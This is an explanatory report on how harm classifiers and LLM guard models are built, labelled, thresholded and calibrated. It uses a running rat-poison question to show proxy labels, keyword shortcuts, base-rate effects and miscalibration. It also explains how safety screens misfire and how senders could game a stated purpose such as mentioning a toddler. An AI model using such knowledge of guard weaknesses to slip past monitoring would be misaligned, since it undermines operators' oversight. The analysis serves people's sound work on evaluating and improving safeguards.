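# Harm classifiers trained on correlational data: what they measure and how they go wrong

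## How a harm flag is built

A harm classifier is a computer model that takes in a text and returns a harm score between 0 and 1, which operators usually treat as the probability that the text is harmful. Online platforms use harm classifiers to moderate posts and comments. Chatbot companies use them to screen what people type and what the language model writes back, and engineers call a classifier in that role a guard model. When the score passes a limit the operator chose, the system raises a flag. It may then block the text, send it to a person for review, or close the account it came from.

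A parent whose toddler has found the bait box could type "How much rat poison is dangerous, and how soon do symptoms appear?", and so could someone who intends to poison a relative. A classifier that receives only this text must give both requests the same score, because the wording is identical and does not reveal the writer's intent. At best, the classifier can estimate how often similar texts were labeled "harmful" in its training data.

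Those labels usually record that a reader judged a text dangerous or that a moderator once removed it. They seldom record a harmful act, such as a poisoning. This report calls a set of texts with such labels a harm-correlation dataset, and a model meant to estimate how likely a text is to lead to harm outside the text a harm-potential classifier. The central question about these systems is how far the score tracks harmful intent and how far it tracks words, topics, dialects and styles that happened to go with the label. Much of the answer depends on the decisions builders make as they write a policy, collect texts, label them, train a model, read a score off it, set a threshold and attach an action, in that order.

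### Policy, texts and labels

The policy lists the kinds of content that count as harmful and sets the threshold for each. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's moderation system, which has five main categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. Some categories are graded by severity. A call for violence against a group ranks above a derogatory stereotype, and a neutral mention of the group does not count as harmful. The policy classifies texts rather than their writers. It counts "I will kill you" as violence, although Markov and colleagues accept that the same sentence may be unobjectionable in fiction.

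Policies for guard models are often wider, because they have to cover requests for help as well as abuse. The policy in Meta's *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) covers statements that "could help people plan or execute" certain crimes. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, aims to catch attempts to draw unsafe answers from a model and also "queries that raise potentially harmful topics". Read literally, that second clause covers the parent's question about rat poison. Other policies make exceptions. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024), for example, permits medical terms and sex education under its heading for sexual content.

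Next the builders need texts, and harmful ones are rare. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled and hateful threats in 0.017%. They therefore combined texts drawn at random from production traffic with texts that the current model scored high and texts that it scored near 0.5. This method found up to 22 times as many undesired samples as random sampling, but it also lets the current model's scores strongly influence which texts its successor learns from.

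Many builders now have a language model write the texts. The ShieldGemma team generated 100,000 examples from lists of topics, harm types and use cases, added 20,000 harder or more varied ones and 14,000 from an existing dataset, then cut the total to 15,000 for labelling. The Qwen Team told its generator to include keywords for each harm category, such as "bomb" and "TNT" for explosives. It also made pairs of similar texts, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier would not treat "make" as a sign of danger. This pair does not stop the classifier from relying on "bomb", since that word still separates the harmful text from the harmless one. Audits of training data have found many such keyword shortcuts.

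Inan and colleagues took opening prompts from an Anthropic dataset, had a Llama model write responses to them, and ended with 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. About 48% of the prompts were labelled unsafe, a mix that bears little resemblance to real traffic.

Labelling comes next. Every common source of labels supplies a proxy label, one that stands in for what the builders want to know.

| Source of the label | What the label records | What it leaves open |
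|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators | A reader judged that the text breaks the policy | Why the writer wrote it, and what followed |
| Past moderator decisions | A moderator removed or kept the text under the rules of the day | How the moderator would have treated texts that nobody reported |
| Banned accounts | The text came from an account that the platform closed | Whether this text had anything to do with the ban |
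| Language-model judges | Another model, given the policy, returned "unsafe" | Whether a careful human reader would agree |
| Synthetic examples | A generator received an instruction to write a harmful or a harmless text | Whether it did so; no real writer had a purpose |

Markov and colleagues report that human annotators given imprecise instructions rely on their own judgement, and that the resulting inconsistent labels make the model harder to train. They held regular sessions on borderline cases and had auditors recheck, for each category, ten texts labelled as undesired and ten that the model scored above 0.5. They chose these texts rather than random ones because agreement on a random sample looks excellent when almost everything in it is harmless. The ShieldGemma team asked three raters about each text and kept the majority's answer. Annotators disagree often, but this method records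 a two-to-one split the same way as a unanimous vote.

Language-model judges are cheaper than human labellers and now do much of the labelling. The Qwen Team built a dataset of more than 1.19 million examples, partly labelled by humans, and had several Qwen models vote on the rest. Against a human-labelled validation set, the vote reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed items and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) above 0.9. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), which covers models that handle both images and text, describes a similar method. Three models each mark an item as safe, potentially harmful or harmful, and the researchers compare the majority verdict with human experts. They exclude items on which all three models differ, so the agreement figure leaves out some of the most contested cases. Both projects judge the machine's labels against human opinion about a text, which puts those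 labels one step further from any actual harm. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) adds another step by training smaller classifiers on the verdicts of Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's model.

Synthetic examples can come with a label attached, since the builders know what they asked the generator to write. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) relies on training data generated under the guidance of a written "constitution" of harmful and permissible categories. The attached labels may be unreliable, however. When Markov and colleagues used them and added twice as many generated texts as they had properly labelled ones, performance fell, and they suspect that noise in the added data was the cause. The ShieldGemma team did not assume that its generator had followed instructions, and had human raters decide the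 labels.

A harm label can depend heavily on the policy as well as the text. Llama Guard receives a list of forbidden categories along with the text it classifies. For some training examples, Inan and colleagues deleted from the list every category that the text violated and changed the label to "safe", leaving the text itself unchanged. For Llama Guard, "unsafe" therefore means that a text falls under a category on the supplied list, so an operator can change the correct label by shortening the list.

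### Training, and three meanings of "Bayesian"

Training adjusts a model until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The procedure has access to the labels but not to the harm itself, and it gives weight to any feature of the text that helps predict the labels.

People often call the result "Bayesian", a word with at least three meanings here. It can refer to a naive Bayes filter, an old and simple classifier that counts words. More loosely, it can refer to any harm score read as a posterior probability, which is the probability of the label given the text. A large neural network can produce such a score without counting words. Statisticians use the word more strictly, for methods that track uncertainty about the model itself. Such a method considers many settings of the model that fit the training data, scores the text under each, and reports how much the scores vary. A naive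 Bayes filter normally uses one fixed table of counts, so it is not Bayesian in this stricter sense.

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 0.1 corresponds to odds of 0.1 to 0.9, or 1 to 9. The rule is then:

odds of the label "harmful" after reading the text = odds before reading × (probability of the text among harmful-labelled texts ÷ probability of the text among all others)

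The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Nobody can estimate it directly for a whole sentence, because most sentences occur only once. A naive Bayes filter therefore treats words as independent of one another within each class, calculates a ratio for each word, and multiplies the ratios together.

Suppose a training set holds 1,000 texts, of which 100 carry the label "harmful".

| Word | Among the 100 labelled harmful | Among the other 900 | Ratio |
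|---|---|---|---|
| "poison" | 30 (30%) | 9 (1%) | 30 |
| "symptoms" | 5 (5%) | 90 (10%) | 0.5 |

Before the classifier reads a text, the odds of harm are 100 to 900, or 1/9. The word "poison" multiplies the odds by 30. The word "symptoms" halves them, because in this training set people who mention symptoms are mostly asking about health. A text with both words has odds of 1/9 × 30 × 0.5, or about 1.67, which is a probability of 0.625.

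This calculation counts only the words that are present, but the textbook chapter *Probabilistic Classifiers* points out that absent words are evidence too. A text with "poison" but without "symptoms" should get a further factor of 0.95/0.90, which raises its score slightly, from 0.77 to 0.78. The chapter also warns that a word that never occurs in one of the classes gets an estimated probability of zero for that class, which makes the whole product zero. Practitioners therefore add a small artificial count to each word.

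The assumption of independence causes a more serious problem. Suppose "rat" occurs in exactly the same 39 texts as "poison", so its ratio is also 30. A filter that counts all three words then calculates odds of 1.67 × 30 = 50, and a score of 0.98. But "rat" adds no information, because it appears in every text that contains "poison". Of the 39 texts with both words, 30 carry the harmful label, or 77%, which is the same share as for "poison" alone. The naive score for the pair is 0.99.

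Words in real text often occur together. In a 2000 technical report, *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes’ Posterior Estimates*, Bennett gave evidence that naive Bayes estimates quickly approach zero or one as documents get longer, because new words do not always add new information. The filter can still sort texts well. *Improved Naive Bayes for Extremely Skewed Misclassification Costs* describes the method as often surprisingly accurate in its decisions but poor at assessing its own confidence. Models that learn all their weights together, as modern classifiers do, can account for the overlap by sharing the weight between "rat" and "poison". They avoid this error but learn from the same proxy labels.

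### From spam filters to guard models

The first automatic filters used lists of forbidden words. In *Paul Graham provides stunning answer to spam e-mails*, Livingston (2002) recalls a family filter that halted the computer whenever the word "bomb" appeared, supposedly to keep children away from bomb-making instructions. It also stopped students who were researching the Unabomber.

Statistical filters replaced the list with estimated probabilities. In 1998 Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, trained a naive Bayes filter on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 later ones. They objected to fixed rules because a rule gives only a yes or no, whereas losing a legitimate message is far worse than letting junk through. Their filter therefore discarded a message only if its estimated probability of being junk exceeded 99.9%. Besides words, it used about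 20 other features, including the type of the sender's internet domain. They also remark that most junk mail arrives at night, which helps identify junk but has nothing to do with what is wrong with it.

In his widely read essay *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) argued that a rule-based filter assigns a score and "no one knows what it means", whereas a Bayesian filter assigns an actual probability. In his own mail, "sex" indicated a 97% probability of spam and "sexy" 99%, and he combined the two into 99.97%. That calculation is correct only if the words occur independently, and these two plainly do not. He also set several other numbers by trial and error, doubling the counts from legitimate mail to protect it and giving any word the filter had never met a value of 0.4. His formula also starts from even odds, whatever the real share of spam in the mailbox. Sahami and colleagues had been more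 careful, as they did not believe that their filter gave very accurate probabilities and kept the 99.9% threshold because it worked.

Spam filters had an advantage over harm classifiers because their labels could nearly match what they were meant to detect. Graham proposed two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam, so that each user's choices would supply the labels. Spam is roughly mail that the recipient does not want, and recipients who press the spam button are labeling the message as unwanted.

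Perspective API, a Google service that dates from 2017, uses a classifier to score online comments for toxicity. OpenAI's moderation system came later and covers a broader list of categories. For OpenAI's system, annotators label texts that other people wrote, and they have to interpret a policy category to decide whether it applies.

Inan and colleagues then argued that the existing moderation services suited chatbots badly. The services did not distinguish between a user who asks for something and an assistant that provides it, they enforced one fixed policy, and they used small models. Their alternative, Llama Guard, is a language model with seven billion parameters that they trained further to answer a question about a conversation. Its instructions contain the policy, the conversation and the required form of the answer, which is "safe" or "unsafe", with the violated categories listed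 after "unsafe". ShieldGemma, Qwen3Guard and others have followed this pattern. Some recent guards reason before they answer. *RealGuard* (2026) does this reasoning inside the network and uses between 82 and 167 times fewer reasoning tokens (units of text or of internal computation) than an earlier model that writes its reasoning out.

A guard model that answers with a word must also produce a numerical score. Before a language model writes each token, it computes a value, called a logit, for every token it could write next. The usual method, described in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), takes the logits of the two verdict words, leaves out the rest of the vocabulary, and converts the pair into probabilities that sum to one.

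harm score = exp(u) ÷ (exp(u) + exp(s))

Here u is the logit of "unsafe" and s is the logit of "safe". The score depends only on the gap u − s. A gap of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. An operator who picks the more probable of the two words is using a threshold of 0.5.

Developers can do this conversion in different ways. ShieldGemma's formula divides the log-likelihoods of its verdict words, "Yes" and "No", by a temperature. If the log-likelihood of "Yes" is 3 higher than that of "No", raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.82. The text keeps its rank among other texts but no longer passes a threshold of 0.9. *TWGuard* (2026), a guard adapted to Taiwanese usage, uses the verdict word's probability within the whole vocabulary. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.6, "safe" 0.3 and all other words together 0.1, TWGuard's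 score is 0.6, while the conversion in Liu and colleagues, which counts only the two verdict words, gives 0.67. Neither number can be called the probability of harm without further argument, and Liu and colleagues found that guard models tend to be overconfident.

A naive Bayes filter, an older method, compares how probable a text would be if it were harmful with how probable it would be if it were not. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) does something similar with a modern generative model, which scores a text by how well it can reconstruct that text under each class. The model's overall F1 score is 84.91 out of 100, almost the same as the 84.83 scored by WildGuard, a leading guard that returns a verdict directly.

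### Thresholds, errors and actions

The threshold is the score at which a text receives a flag. Three measures describe what a filter does at a given threshold, and the 1,000 texts from the earlier example can illustrate them. A crude filter that flags every text containing "poison" flags 39 of these texts, 30 of which are labeled harmful.

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags: 30 of 100, or 30%.
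- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags: 9 of 900, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful: 30 of 39, or 77%.

In all three, "harmful" means "labelled harmful", because the evaluators have only the labels to go by. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. For this filter it is 0.43. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of harmful items in the traffic, which here is a generous 10%.

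Lowering a threshold never lowers recall or the false positive rate. In the naive Bayes example, the text with "poison" and "symptoms" scores 0.625, so the filter flags it at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.7. When the filter also counts "rat", the score rises to 0.98, above even the 0.9 threshold that Graham used for spam. The filter then flags the parent's question as harmful because it counted one piece of evidence twice.

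Choosing a threshold means judging how bad a missed danger is compared with a needless refusal, and builders choose very different ones. Sahami and colleagues chose 0.999. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for Bangla-language prompts, refuses a prompt once the estimated probability of "unsafe" reaches 0.43, and has a second setting of 0.35 for operators who want higher recall. At 0.43, the guard can refuse a prompt with an estimated 57% chance of not being unsafe, so a refusal does not mean that the prompt was probably harmful. That may be a sensible policy if a missed danger is much worse than a needless refusal. *PGuard* (2026), which scores a conversation token by token, has separate thresholds for each category of harm, and different settings for questions and answers.

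The mix of training data, like the threshold, can shift the line between safe and unsafe. When the Qwen Team doubled the share of safe examples, the model reclassified some borderline texts from unsafe to safe. The team used this effect by training pairs of models on different mixes and marking the texts on which they disagreed as "controversial", a middle label that operators can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On ToxicChat, a benchmark of real user prompts, the largest version has an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another benchmark, it has an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. Which mode scores better depends on where each benchmark's creators drew the line in their own labels.

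The last decision is what happens when text is flagged. The simplest action is to block the text or refuse to answer. A system can also reroute the text. PGuard's lightweight first stage scores all traffic and passes only flagged content to a slower model that reasons about the case. BanglaVeilGuard sends a prompt to review if the prompt has not crossed the refusal threshold and no class reaches a high enough probability. Operators may also count flags per account and ban users who collect too many.

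These actions affect innocent users to different degrees. A reroute may delay the worried parent's answer by a second or two, a refusal denies them an answer when they urgently need it, and a ban takes away their account. A ban can also affect the next training set. If the operator treats messages from banned accounts as examples of harm, the parent's question is labeled harmful, and the ratio for "poison" goes up.

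## What a harm score can mean

When a guard model returns 0.95 for the question about rat poison, an operator could take the number as an estimate of any of these probabilities:

- the probability that a labeller would mark the text as harmful
- the probability that the person who sent it means harm
- the probability that harm follows.

A harm score can mean the probability that annotators label a text harmful, that its sender intends harm, or that harm results. These probabilities can differ greatly for the same text. Suppose 1,000 people send the same question about a poison in a year. The labeling policy covers dangerous topics, and annotators mark the question as harmful 70% of the time. Five of the senders plan to poison someone, and one of them does. The probability of the label is then 0.70, the probability of harmful intent is 0.005 and the probability of harm is 0.001. A harm-correlation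 dataset contains evidence only about the label, so a classifier that has learned its training data perfectly returns 0.70.

For any given text, label and intent are linked as follows:

probability of the label = (share of senders who mean harm × rate at which annotators label their texts harmful) + (share of senders who do not × rate at which annotators label theirs harmful)

The probability of the label equals the probability of intent if annotators mark every text from a sender who means harm and no text from anyone else. Annotators who see only the text cannot do that here, because both groups sent the same words. They mark 70% of the texts from each group, so the probability of the label is 0.70 however many of the senders are poisoners. Except by coincidence, the two probabilities are equal only where the wording shows the writer's purpose and the annotators read it correctly.

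Inferring harm from intent requires two further assumptions, that everyone who means harm succeeds and that nobody causes harm by accident. The second is false if a parent misreads the answer and waits at home too long. Even if the score is used only to estimate the label, it has to be accurate on the traffic the operator receives, which may differ a lot from the training data.

In an aside in *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) distinguishes two ways a text and its label can be causally related. The writer may have had the label in mind while producing the text, which makes the text an effect of the label, or an annotator may have chosen the label by reading the text, regardless of what the writer intended. Most harm labels arise in the second way, but people who read a score as a measure of intent assume the first.

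### Rare harm and false flags

If 1 text in 10,000 on a service is harmful, a million texts include 100 harmful ones. A classifier with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 90 of those, along with 1% of the 999,900 harmless texts, which is 9,999. Its precision is therefore 90 ÷ 10,089, or about 0.9%. The table shows the effect of changing the recall or the false positive rate.

| Recall | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
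|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| 90% | 0.009% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

Raising recall to 100% makes almost no difference to precision. Cutting the false positive rate to a twentieth of its original value raises precision to 15%. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier can flag only about 1 in 11,000 harmless texts.

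Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argues that even accurate software for detecting break-ins on computer networks can raise mostly false alarms, because break-ins are rare. He opens with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. He then imagines a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If the detector catches only 70% of intrusions at that false positive rate, the share of real alarms drops only to 58%. Axelsson concludes that the false alarm rate limits such systems far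 more than the detection rate does.

He also considered how people respond to false alarms. Nobody had run experiments on this in computer security, so he drew on research into operators of power stations, paper mills and ships. He concluded that most operators would lose all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. A moderator reviewing flags with a precision of 0.9% would have to read about 112 texts to find one that is harmful.

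Benchmark results don't show this problem because the benchmarks contain so much harmful text. Liu and colleagues report that 754 of the 1,725 prompts are harmful in WildGuardMix, one of the test sets on which they evaluated guard models. On that mix, the classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 98.6%, compared with 0.9% on the imagined service. Two of their other test sets, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench Prompt, contain no harmless prompts, so a guard cannot produce a false positive on them.

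Changing the base rate can also change which of two detectors looks better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images are synthetic, a single detector has a precision of 57%, while an ensemble of several has 13%, because the ensemble's false positive rate is 9.4 times as high. The paper advises practitioners to derive thresholds from their own base rate.

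That advice is hard to follow for harm, because operators rarely know the base rate they need. OpenAI's figure of 0.04% for self-harm prompts measures how often prompts were labelled as self-harm. An operator can estimate such a rate by labelling a random sample, but has no comparable way to sample senders' intentions. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against fraudulent calls, recommends reporting precision across a plausible range of base rates. In its example, a defence stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of benign interactions through. The defence's precision is 47.6% if 1% of interactions are attacks and 8.3% if 0.1% are. The paper also suggests running checks only at high-value decision points, where attacks make up a larger share of interactions.

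### Correcting a score for the base rate

An operator who knows both base rates can correct the score. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the score already contains the odds of harm in the training data. The correction divides those odds out and multiplies by the odds in real traffic:

corrected odds = odds given by the score × (odds of harm in traffic ÷ odds of harm in training data)

A calibrated score of 0.95 from a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts corresponds to odds of 19 to 1 that a text is harmful. Those odds assume that harmful and harmless texts are equally common. If only 1 text in 10,000 is harmful in the traffic being classified, the corrected odds are 19 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.19%. The text is still 19 times as typical of harmful writing as of harmless writing, but harmless writing is 9,999 times as common. For the corrected probability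 to pass 50%, the original score would have to exceed 0.9999.

*Safety Reconstructed* is unusually explicit about the base rate assumed by its guard model, LLaDA-Guard. The formula for the model's harm score assumes that the labels "safe" and "unsafe" are equally common, and the 40,000 training examples were split evenly between them. The researchers kept a threshold of 0.5 in their tests, partly because operators often do not know the real proportion of unsafe content.

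The correction itself assumes that harmful texts in traffic resemble harmful texts in training, and that harmless texts in traffic resemble harmless texts in training. Builders often violate this assumption on purpose, for example by filling the harmless half of the training data with hard negatives, such as innocent questions about poison. Harmless texts that look harmful are then more common in training than in real traffic, so the factor of 19 would understate the evidence and the true probability would be higher than 0.19%. An operator can check by having people label a sample of high-scoring texts from real traffic, though this again measures labels rather than harm itself.

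For any of this to be useful, a score also has to distinguish among the most suspicious texts, and some guard models' scores do not. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were pinned at 0 or 1. With false positives limited to 1%, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall. Even a 1% limit would be far too loose if only 1 in 10,000 texts were harmful.

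### A threshold based on costs

Once a score is a usable probability, the threshold follows from the costs of the two possible errors. Let p be the probability that a text is harmful, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. Rearranged, this gives:

flag if p > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose a needless refusal does 1 unit of harm and a dangerous answer does 99. The threshold for refusing is then 1 ÷ 100, or 0.01. A text with a corrected probability of 0.0019 should get an answer, but an operator who used its raw score of 0.95 would refuse. If the action is a ban and a wrongful ban does 50 units of harm, the threshold rises to 50 ÷ 149, or about 0.34, so an operator needs a separate threshold for each action. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* makes the same point about telephone fraud, where more false alarms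 may be justified for a callback before a large transfer than for blocking routine calls.

The rule also works in reverse, so an existing threshold implies how bad one kind of error is relative to the other. Sahami and colleagues set their junk mail filter's threshold at 0.999, which makes sense if losing a legitimate message is 999 times as bad as letting junk through. BanglaVeilGuard's refusal threshold of 0.43 implies that a needless refusal is about three-quarters as bad as a missed unsafe prompt. Both calculations assume that the scores are accurate probabilities for the messages or prompts being classified, and Sahami and colleagues doubted that theirs were.

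The rule also needs the right p. For the rat poison question, the probability of the label is 0.70, far above the threshold of 0.01, but the probability of harmful intent is 0.005, which is below it. An operator who bases the threshold on the harm of poisonings but compares it with the probability of the label would refuse all 1,000 senders. Using the probability of intent with the same threshold would favour answering them. M should include only the harm that a flag would prevent, which is very little if a poisoner can find the same facts on the packet.

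### Identical words from different people

No improvement to a text-only classifier, whether a larger model, more training data or flawless labels, can separate the five poisoners from the other 995 senders, because they all sent the same words. The most accurate score it can give any of them is 0.005. Flagging the question catches all five poisoners but wrongly flags 995 people, while not flagging it misses all five. Flagging a random half of the messages would halve both numbers on average and leave precision at 0.5%. Refusing everyone can still be the right choice under the cost rule if a miss is more than 199 times as bad as a false alarm, but that would be a policy about the question and would not show which senders are poisoners.

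In other cases, the text does contain evidence of purpose. "My toddler has eaten rat poison, how soon do symptoms appear?" and "How much rat poison could I give my husband before he notices symptoms?" share a topic and most of their vocabulary. If a classifier scores them equally because both contain "rat poison", the classifier is at fault, and better training data could correct the error. Researchers have seen similar behavior in guard models, whose scores jump as soon as a phrase such as "credit card details" appears. It is impossible to tell from a wrong flag alone whether the text lacked the information or the classifier failed to use it, and the two problems need different remedies.

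A stated purpose is evidence of harmlessness only while few harmful senders fake it. Suppose 400 of the 995 harmless senders mention a toddler and one of the five poisoners does. Among people who mention a toddler, 1 in 401 is a poisoner, or 0.25%, which is half the overall rate. If the poisoners learn that mentioning a toddler gets an answer and all five do it, the figure rises to 5 in 405, or 1.2%, so mentioning a toddler would then raise the estimate instead of lowering it.

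To estimate intent more accurately, an operator needs information from outside the message. Earlier turns of the conversation are the easiest to get, since the service already holds them. Account history may add more. Suppose a pattern in someone's past messages occurs for two of the five poisoners and for 10 of the other 995 senders. The pattern is strong evidence because it is about 40 times as common among the poisoners, and it raises the probability of harmful intent from 0.5% to 17%. But ten of the 12 people with the pattern are innocent, and three of the poisoners do not show it.

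To use such history, the operator must store people's questions, link them to accounts and search them, and some people with a medical or family worry may then stop asking. Past flags are particularly poor evidence because they can repeat the same mistake. If a pharmacist's questions about poison keep triggering the same shortcut, a system that treats ten flags as separate evidence makes the same double-counting error as a naive Bayes filter.

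Verifying identity is more useful for clearing people than for identifying offenders. If a service knows that a user is a licensed pest controller, it has a good reason to answer. But it must collect and protect documents to know this, and anyone who lacks them or prefers to stay anonymous remains under suspicion. People can also borrow or steal credentials, and a genuine licence does not show why its holder made a particular request.

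Context can also mislead a classifier. Guard models often judge an assistant's answer together with the user's question. Liu and colleagues replaced the answer with a blank space, which cannot be harmful. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank an average 63% probability of being safe after a safe question and 16% after an unsafe one. *Safety Reconstructed* paired the same safe answer with a safe question and then with an unsafe one. Switching to the unsafe question raised the share of "unsafe" verdicts by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and by 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It made no difference for ShieldGemma, which uses separate instructions for judging questions and answers.

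### When a correlated word is a shortcut

Researchers disagree about when a correlation is spurious, and so about whether a classifier is wrong to rely on a word such as "poison". Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of one word, gives any information about the label. With two labels, each must have a probability of 0.5 given any one word. They argue that tasks which require understanding language should meet this standard, so every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. In their example, "amazing" usually accompanies praise in film reviews, but a competent reader knows about negation and sarcasm and does not decide on that word alone.

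Their paper also explains why collecting more data does not help. Suppose half of the texts with "poison" in a pool are harmful, but the people building the dataset tend to overlook harmless uses and leave out each one with probability r. The share of harmful texts among those with "poison" then becomes 1 ÷ (2 − r). If r is 0.5, the share is two-thirds. A dataset a thousand times as large, gathered in the same way, would have the same share and would give a model even stronger statistical evidence for it.

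Models do pick up such correlations. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the main dataset, words with a strong statistical link to one of these labels raised its predicted probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than words with a weak link. Liu and colleagues ran a similar check on guard models. The original Llama Guard gave a blank prompt a 76% probability of being safe, but gave the one-word prompt "unsafe" only 18%. WildGuard's probability changed much less, from 99.5% to 92%.

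Eisenstein replied that correlations can mean different things. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a good review, but "pizza" does so only because the reviewers happen to like pizza. The review stays positive if "pizza" is replaced with "movie", but usually not if "amazing" is replaced with "greasy". Eisenstein calls a label invariant to a feature if changing the feature doesn't change the label. He worries about features that predict a label even though the label is invariant to them, because these correlations depend on the habits of one group of writers. Another group may dislike pizza, but hardly anyone uses "amazing" to mean bad.

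He also shows that a dataset can pass Gardner's test while the label depends on every word tested. For example, a dataset might contain equal numbers of reviews that call a dish "delicious", "not delicious", "disappointing" and "not disappointing". Half of the reviews with "not" are positive, and so are half of those with "delicious", so neither word predicts the label by itself. Yet adding or removing "not" reverses the label, and so does swapping "delicious" for "disappointing". Such balance is very unlikely in real language, and Eisenstein concludes that statistics alone cannot identify the harmful correlations, so someone who knows the subject has to say which changes should matter.

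*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, a 2021 survey, describes two kinds of test that apply such knowledge. Invariance tests change something that should be irrelevant and check that the prediction stays the same. Sensitivity tests make the smallest change that should reverse the label and check that the prediction reverses too. For a harm classifier, an invariance test might rewrite a comment in another dialect, and a sensitivity test might replace the toddler in the poison question with the husband.

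Replacing "poison" with "soup" usually makes a harmful request harmless, so the word matters, even though most people who use it mean no harm. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features like this, on which the label depends, are more common in language tasks than purely accidental ones, and that a model should not be invariant to them. By that reasoning, training a classifier to disregard "poison" would be a mistake, and it should instead use the word together with the rest of the sentence.

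Whether a feature is spurious also depends on which probability the operator wants to estimate. Suppose annotators rate comments in a dialect they do not speak as more toxic than the same comments in standard English. Rewriting a standard English comment in that dialect then changes its label. Because dialect partly causes the label, it is not a spurious predictor of the label, even by Eisenstein's causal standard. It is still a spurious predictor of intent, since the writer's purpose is the same in both versions. A classifier that penalises the dialect will agree well with labels from the same annotators, so its bias will count as accuracy when it is tested against those labels.

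Gardner and colleagues concede that a classifier relying on the word "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants to sort film reviews. The operator of a harm classifier could defend its reliance on "poison" in the same way. This defence holds as long as the traffic stays similar and the operator can tolerate the errors. It would fail on a forum for pest controllers, where people often mention poison for harmless reasons.

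### Calibration

Calibration is the narrower question of whether scores match the frequency of the labels. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 carry the harmful label. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error. For a guard model, they typically take its confidence in whichever verdict it gave, so a harm score of 0.05 counts as 95% confidence in "safe". They sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size.

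Suppose a guard model gives 60 verdicts at 95% confidence, of which 48 (80%) are correct, and 40 verdicts at 60% confidence, of which 24 (60%) are correct. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 15 percentage points in the first bin and zero in the second. The first bin holds 60% of the verdicts, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 15 = 9 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues measured the calibration error of nine guard models on twelve public benchmarks. The lowest average error was 14.4% for prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% for responses, from MD-Judge. They note that an error above 10% usually counts as poor. WildGuard's error also varied widely between benchmarks; it was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. Several models, including WildGuard, gave most of their verdicts with at least 90% confidence. On a set of prompts written to defeat safety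 measures, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%, so a guard model can get most verdicts right and still give misleading probabilities.

Liu and colleagues also tried to correct the scores without retraining, but no method worked for every model. Temperature scaling, the kind of adjustment in ShieldGemma's formula, reduced WildGuard's average error on prompts only from 14.4% to 14.0%. Contextual calibration, which measures a model's bias on blank input and adjusts for it, helped most of the guards on prompts but raised WildGuard's error to 24.1%.

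Those guards date from 2023 and 2024. *Safety Reconstructed* reports newer measurements for 13 models, averaged over seven benchmarks.

| Guard model | Liu and colleagues, prompts | Liu and colleagues, responses | *Safety Reconstructed*, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 16.1% | 24.0% | 9.5% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 18.8% | 10.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | not tested | not tested | 12.7% |
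| Qwen3Guard (8B) | not tested | not tested | 13.8% |
| LLaDA-Guard | not tested | not tested | 8.8% |

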